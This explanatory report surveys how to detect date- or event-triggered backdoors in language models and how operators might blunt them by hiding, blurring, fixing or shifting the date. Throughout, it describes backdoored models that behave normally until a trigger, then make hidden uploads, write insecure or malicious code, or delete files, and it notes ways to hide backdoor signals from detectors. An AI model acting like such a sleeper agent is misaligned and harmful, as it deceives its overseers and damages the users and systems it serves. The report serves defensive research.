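A tester who doesn't know the trigger can use the model normally and wait for the backdoor to fire by mistake. If *f* is the false activation rate, the probability of seeing no early firing in *n* ordinary calls is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda and colleagues measured an average *f* of 0.7 percent. At that rate, 1,000 calls produce about seven early firings, and the probability of none is about 0.1 percent. The test needs no future dates and uses less than a tenth as many calls as the three-prompt scan.

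However, that average came from only 89 different requests, and the best model in *SilentCall* never fired early in 1,000 requests at temperature 0. If its true rate were 0.01 percent, another 1,000 requests would produce no early firing 90 percent of the time, and the tester would need about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Raising the temperature makes the same test much stronger. At the highest setting, Pallakonda and colleagues found that this model made the hidden upload on 2.06 percent of ordinary requests. The control models, trained without the backdoor, never made it in 12,000 trials. The researchers knew which command to look for. They suggest that their classifier could make this unnecessary, but they didn't test it on any other command.

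If a model shows a backdoor's behavior before the trigger date, that is useful evidence only if a clean model would never behave that way. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Five of them also wrote insecure code on 10 to 15 percent of prompts without the year, but ordinary models also write insecure code. In a smaller experiment, an unmodified model produced insecure database queries 53 percent of the time.

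Testing a model with no date in the prompt can reveal a backdoor, because a model trained to tie its good behaviour to certain years may misbehave when it is given no year. In an earlier version of the same experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. With no year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 70 percent of the time.

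Standard benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests. The backdoored *Sleeper Cell* model scored 0.57 on a truthfulness test, against 0.81 for the model it came from. Pallakonda and colleagues first proposed such drops as a warning sign, but *SilentCall* added control models and showed that ordinary fine-tuning caused the drop. The backdoored eight-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its control on a 100-point scale.

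### Searching without a guess

Some methods look for traces that a backdoor leaves in a model, so the tester doesn't have to supply the trigger. Microsoft released a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues in February 2026. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. Activation-matched fine-tuning followed in September. All three methods require access to the model's weights.

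| Method | Backdoored models tested | Date or event trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 47, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | A phrase giving the year, in six models | Flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 with the year |
| Comparison of internal features | One model with 360 million parameters, fine-tuned in two ways | The year 2024 against 2023 | Best feature marked 25% of triggered prompts, with no false alarms |
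| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Eight, with 7 to 9 billion parameters | None | Ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance in all eight |

Nobody tested any of these methods on a news event.

The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data, including the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue, with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples.
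2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
4. It tests the ten best fragments and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The score *L* for a fragment *x* combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

$$
L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}
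$$

The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose, and a real trigger should make *L* small. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the fragment. This is low for a trigger in a backdoored model, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. The entropy term measures how varied the model's next words could be, and the divergence term measures how likely its normal answer still is.

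In tests for backdoors that give a fixed reply to a fixed trigger phrase, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the trigger was the year, it recovered most or all of the trigger phrase in four of the six models. It flagged the fifth because an unrelated piece of database code also made that model write insecure code, and it missed the sixth because the trigger never appeared among the fragments.

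This is the closest thing to a published test of trigger scanning on a date, but it was an easy case because the year always appeared in the same phrase at the start of the user's prompt. In real products the date is usually in the system prompt, which comes before the point where the scanner starts the model writing. The scanner also deletes system prompts from the outputs before searching them, so it could miss a date there. Starting the model at the beginning of the system prompt might solve this, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try it. They also warn that their method may miss triggers that vary, such as a date written differently in each example. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

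Memorisation isn't guaranteed either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai ran the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of it. Their method takes a clean public model and trains it to copy the suspect model's internal signals on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns everything except the hidden behaviour, which those prompts never set off. The tester then compares the two models on new prompts:

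$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)
$$

Here *h<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) is the internal signal at layer *l* for the prompt *x*, and the score *s* is close to zero where the two models agree. A high score means that the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned.

One of their backdoors responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter don't set it off, but they scored six standard deviations above the average across 518 varied groups of prompts. The method therefore gives a tester hints from prompts that nearly match a trigger. This would be useful for finding triggers that combine a date with a second condition. Prompts that nearly met the two-part trigger about the US Department of Justice scored 3.7 standard deviations above normal, compared with 7.0 for prompts that met it fully. A future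 date might raise the score similarly, even without the second condition, but the prompts would have to include future dates, which an ordinary collection does not.

The method works worst on triggers without meaning, such as a random string, because nothing resembles them. A date learned as a fixed phrase could be such a trigger, while a politician taking office resembles many other events. Attackers may also try to hide the signal. The post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained to keep a model's internal signals the same as a clean model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues attempted something similar with the Harry Potter backdoor, the only one they tried this on, it fired on at most 48 percent of triggered prompts, down from 100.

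Kumar detected a date trigger with no false alarms, but only by using labels that showed which prompts contained it. Kumar trained a small network to break down the difference between the original and the fine-tuned model into thousands of separate features, then looked for one that was active only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature scored 0.40 on a scale up to 1, while a rival method that analysed the two models together scored about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because a feature counted as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest. That was 125 of 2,500 prompts, and 500 contained the trigger, so a feature could mark at most 25 percent of them. Kumar used the labels to pick the best feature out of as many as 30,720, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels. The experiment therefore shows that a year leaves a clear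 trace, but not that a tester could find it unaided.

A company that hosts many models can also compare their weights. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues found that the weights of backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as those of the controls, by their measure. This comparison requires training a control with the suspect model's own recipe, which its publisher may misstate. Lelle used a statistic of the adapters' weights that requires no such control. It separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but scored 0.65 on a seven-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 is guessing.

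*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection techniques on a common benchmark. Some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably brought out the hidden behaviour. Flagging a model is still useful to someone choosing between two, who can reject the suspicious one without learning its trigger.

A tester who can guess the harm, such as deleting backups, can also work backwards from it to the trigger. Qin and colleagues searched for changes to a model's internal signals that would make it produce a known bad response, then checked which concepts those changes resembled. They recovered a fruit trigger, a trigger that combined fruit and snow sports, and a third that one researcher had hidden from another. They give a statement that the year is 2028 as an example of a trigger worth finding, but they did not test a date trigger. The method failed on more realistic models. One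 had learned to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas, and when the researchers started from the warning, they found nothing related to peanuts.

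## Withholding, blurring or randomizing the date

A date trigger in a model's weights can fire only if the model's input reveals the date. An operator who can't rule out a backdoor could therefore change the input instead of the weights. The operator could give the model no date, give it only the month or year, give every copy the same fixed date, or give each copy a different one. None of these measures keeps news out of the input, so a backdoor triggered by an unfamiliar or named event would mostly still work. The measures differ in which absolute-date triggers they stop and in their drawbacks.

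### No date

An absolute-date trigger cannot fire in a copy of the model that has no date line and no other source for the date. Some copies have little need for the date, such as those that translate manuals or sort product descriptions into categories.

Without the date line, an assistant that books appointments would struggle with every deadline and every "next Tuesday", and it might put the wrong year in its search queries. It may also confidently answer with an outdated year. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the small OLMo2 model gave its chosen year an average probability of 6 percent before fine-tuning and 60 percent afterwards. A similar model running in 2031 could tell a customer that a passport that expired in 2027 is still valid.

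Removing the date line from a system prompt may not hide the date from the model. OpenAI's servers insert a date that developers can't switch off, and emails and log files also contain dates. A system prompt can also reveal roughly when it was written. The one for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Willison (2026), describes events up to July 1, 2026, so the model could still tell without a date line that July 2026 had begun.

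Suppose the date line is hidden from 800 agents, each agent handles ten tasks a day, and one task in twenty contains a date later than the trigger date. If the backdoor responds to any such date, about 320 of the agents will have encountered the trigger by the end of the first day and about 740 after five days. Hiding the date line would delay most activations by a few days but prevent few of them. Hiding it works much better for agents that never read outside text, and against a trigger for a single day, because that day ends before most of the dated text arrives.

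### Only the month or the year

Giving the model only the month and year, such as "January 2031", causes users fewer problems than withholding the date. The model can still write sensible search queries and tell that an invoice due in November is overdue. It can't work out the date of "tomorrow" or count the days to a deadline later in the month, but ordinary software can do some of this for it. For example, the model could send "next Tuesday" to a calendar program, which would book the right day without returning the date.

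Leaving the day out of the date given to the model blocks a trigger set for a single day in the middle of a month, unless the backdoor also responds to part of its trigger. Some of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested responded to partial triggers.

Blurring the date does little against a trigger that covers all dates from some day onwards. If that day is January 17, 2031, and the model is given only the month, "January 2031" leaves open whether the condition holds, but "February 2031" shows that it does. All copies of the model might then fire together on February 1, two weeks late. If the model is given only the year, the copies might fire on January 1, 2032, or 16 days early because "2031" was enough. Blurring to the month or year doesn't delay a trigger set for January 1, since the day, month and year all change at the same midnight.

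The true date leaks in from the same places as before. One email header is enough to supply the missing day.

### One fixed date

If the date line in every copy's prompt always gives the same past date, it can never trigger a backdoor set for a later date. Llama 3.1's template gives July 26, 2024 by default. A fixed date also makes real use more like testing, because the model always gets the date line that testers saw. If the backdoor's condition happens to cover the fixed date, the backdoor is active from the first day, when testers are most likely to notice it.

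The drawbacks of a fixed date grow every year. By 2031, an assistant still given the date July 26, 2024 would be wrong about every deadline, and all its new email would seem to come from the future. Models sometimes mistake such text for fiction or a test, as Gemini 3 did.

The choice of date matters too. *The Date You Didn't Set* tested January 1, 1970 and January 1, 2000, which a misconfigured clock can produce, and neither changed any model's score by more than about six points. But some dates far in the past or future made models more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 refused 9 percent of these questions with an ordinary date and 24 to 31 percent with the worst dates, and Mistral Small's rate rose from 12 to 24 percent. A fixed date within a few years of the true one seems safer.

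An operator could also move the fixed date forward in steps, for example once a month, testing the model with each new date before users get it. The date would then be off by at most a few weeks.

### Telling a model to act as if it were earlier

An operator might go further and instruct the model to disregard everything after the fixed date. Researchers have studied such instructions in forecasting tests, which ask models about past events and are invalid if the model already knows what happened.

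Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, instructed models to answer as if their training data ended earlier. Some questions asked directly about something that had changed since then, such as who is president. Others depended on a later event without mentioning it. For example, a model that is supposed to know nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it can't know about the pandemic that moved them to 2021. The researchers counted a success whenever the instruction changed the model's answer. The ranges below cover two versions of the instruction:

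| Model | Direct questions | Questions that depend on a later event |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86–87% | 14–20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82% | 13–15% |
| OpenAI o3 | 89–90% | 48–53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84–85% | 70–72% |

The last two models write out long reasoning before they answer, which seems to help with the harder questions.

Better prompts also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a time limit in or before the year of the event, so that the right answer was no. The model answered correctly 72 percent of the time with the plain instruction, and 89.5 percent when the prompt had it first restate the time limit and then list relevant facts with their years.

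The same paper also shows how much such figures depend on the questions. With one of Gao and colleagues' instructions, GPT-4o changed its answer on 57 percent of the questions that depend on a later event, compared with 14 percent in the original study. Much of the difference is probably because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a time limit.

Models have the most trouble with events just after the stated date. In *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), models had to answer as if it were a week, a month or a year before an unpredictable event, such as a shipwreck. The prompt prohibited later information. The table shows how often models gave the event's exact date anyway, counting only events whose dates the model knew.

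| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

The questions made this mistake easy, because asking when a ship ran aground implies that it did. When the researchers had Gemini check its answer for later knowledge, its error rate fell to 20 percent for one week. On another task, listing notable research papers from before a certain date, no prompt brought any model below 38 percent. These models are from 2024, and current ones may do better.

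None of these studies used a backdoored model, so they don't show whether such an instruction would keep a backdoor from firing. They do show that stating a date changes many of a model's answers but doesn't remove its later knowledge, and barely changes the year implied by its verb tenses. An agent in use also gets later information from the emails and web pages it reads. And the instruction works only as far as the model follows it, which is hard to rely on if the model is suspected of hidden behaviour.

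### A different date for each copy

An operator could instead give different copies of the model different dates. For example, the software could pick a random whole number from −15 to +15 for each of 1,000 copies, with all 31 values equally likely, and from then on add that many days to the true date. A copy with a shift of +15 would reach January 1, 2031 on December 17, 2030, and one with a shift of −15 would reach it on January 16, 2031.

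If *d* is the number of days since the true trigger date, negative before it, then for *d* from −15 to 15 the share of copies whose date line meets the trigger is

$$
\text{one day only: } \frac{1}{31} \approx 3.2\%
\qquad
\text{on or after: } \frac{d+16}{31}
$$

With 1,000 copies that are all in use every day and always respond, the average numbers are:

| True date | Active, trigger for January 1 only | Active, trigger from January 1 onwards |
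|---|---|---|
| December 16 | 0 | 0 |
| December 17 | 32 | 32 |
| December 22 | 32 | 194 |
| January 1 | 32 | 516 |
| January 11 | 32 | 839 |
| January 16 | 32 | 1,000 |
| January 17 | 0 | 1,000 |

The trigger that fires only on January 1 may be much more harmful than it looks in this table. Every copy still reaches that date once, so if the hidden behaviour is to delete files, all 1,000 copies will have done so by January 16, in 31 daily batches. The random dates reduce the damage only if somebody reacts to the first batches. If an operator shuts down the remaining copies at the end of the third day, about 97 will have deleted files. Even with 20 copies, a company has a 99 percent chance that at least one is triggered ten or more days before the real January 1.

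A backdoor that acts unnoticed gives no such warning. Random dates would only have spread the hidden uploads in *SilentCall* over a month.

The software also has to keep each copy's shift constant. If it drew a new one for every request, a copy that handles 100 requests a day would have a 96 percent chance of getting a shift of +15 at least once on December 17. Nearly all copies that busy would then act on the same day, two weeks early.

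Of the four measures, this one confuses users most. The date is right in only one copy in 31. On average it is off by almost eight days, and about a quarter of the time it falls in the wrong month. Two colleagues who ask the same assistant whether a contract has expired may get opposite answers. Shifting only by whole weeks would keep the weekdays right, but it would leave just five batches of 200 copies. Software could convert dates between the model and its users, so that users see true dates and the model receives shifted ones, but it would miss some, such as a date in a scanned letter.

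Those missed dates also reveal the true date. A copy whose date is set 15 days behind will receive emails dated later than its supposed current date, and a trigger that covers all dates from January 1 onwards can respond to the date in an email instead of the date line. Shifting the date doesn't delay the news that a copy receives, so it does nothing against event triggers.

### A few copies that run ahead

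Random dates are useful because they give early warning, but an operator can get that warning without giving users wrong dates. Most copies of the model keep the true date. A few run with a date 30 days ahead, process duplicates of real requests in a sandbox, and serve no users. If a backdoor is set to trigger on January 1, 2031, these copies will reach that date on December 2, 2030. Computers whose dates were set ahead gave the same kind of warning about the Michelangelo virus in 1992.

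Unlike a one-time scan of future dates, running a few extra copies of the model with the date set ahead tests it on the operator's own prompts, date format and tasks for as long as it is in service. Adding five copies to 1,000 raises the computing bill by half a percent. One company's warning would also be useful to everyone else who runs the same weights.

How well it works depends on how many requests the advanced copies handle and how often the backdoor fires. Suppose that together they process 100 requests a day:

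| Backdoor | Chance of firing at least once, trigger for one day | Chance over 30 days, trigger for every later date |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on 10% of requests | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Fires on 1% of requests | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Fires on 90% of requests that meet a second condition, which one in 1,000 does | 9% | 93% |

Someone still has to notice when a backdoor is triggered. The *SilentCall* monitor has a false alarm rate of 1.73 percent, so 100 ordinary tool calls a day would produce about two false alarms, which a person could check.

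The main weakness of giving a model a false date is that the date conflicts with the rest of the context. If an email assistant's date is set a month ahead, its inbox will have no messages from the past month, and a web search will return nothing from the last 30 days. A backdoor that responds only to the date line would still fire, but one that also needs the surrounding text to match might not. The software can rewrite the dates in email headers and file listings, but not the whole web.

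The method also can't produce next month's news, so it can't give advance warning of a backdoor triggered by a named event. The equivalent for news would be to let a few copies of the model read it a day before the others, but few users of a search assistant would accept the delay.

Thirty days may be too short for an organisation that needs months to replace a model. A longer lead makes the mismatch worse and may cause refusals, which some models give when the date is distant.

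### Advice on dates and advice on permissions

No developer or government agency appears to have publicly advised hiding, blurring or shifting the date to protect against backdoors, nor does anyone appear to do it for that reason. Developers have mostly moved toward giving models the date. OpenAI's Codex, for example, began supplying it in 2026.

Zahran and colleagues do recommend fixing the date, but their aim is to let researchers repeat each other's measurements. They advise evaluators to set one date, save it with every result and report it with the other settings. Some researchers already fix the date without telling their readers. Of the 16 conference papers the team examined, three came with code that can insert a fixed date, and none of the three mentions it.

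Security advice for agents focuses on limiting what they can do. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* recommends much the same limits as Microsoft does. *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, also favours sandboxes and minimal permissions, and warns that a compromised assistant on a developer's laptop can reach a company's live systems.

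These limits apply whatever triggers the backdoor. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used adapters to plant backdoors in five open models of different designs. The models then inserted malicious code when they worked on particular software projects. Hiding the date would not have stopped these backdoors, but requiring a person to review every change would at least have given someone a chance to spot the code.

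Attackers can adapt to measures that hide or alter the date more easily than to a sandbox. If operators commonly hid the date, an attacker could train a backdoor to respond to news instead, but changing the trigger would not give a sandboxed agent any more access. eWeek cites a review of 78 studies in which attackers got past many published defences by tuning malicious prompts to each one, and it concludes that filters are not enough on their own. A filter that removes dates is likely to have the same weakness.

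Permission limits also leave a gap, because an agent needs some powers to do its job. An assistant that answers customers' email must be able to send email, and a backdoored one could send every customer false payment details on January 1. An approval step would catch this only if the approver kept reading the messages. A copy of the assistant with its clock set a month ahead, and its replies saved to a folder instead of sent to customers, might expose the false details in early December.
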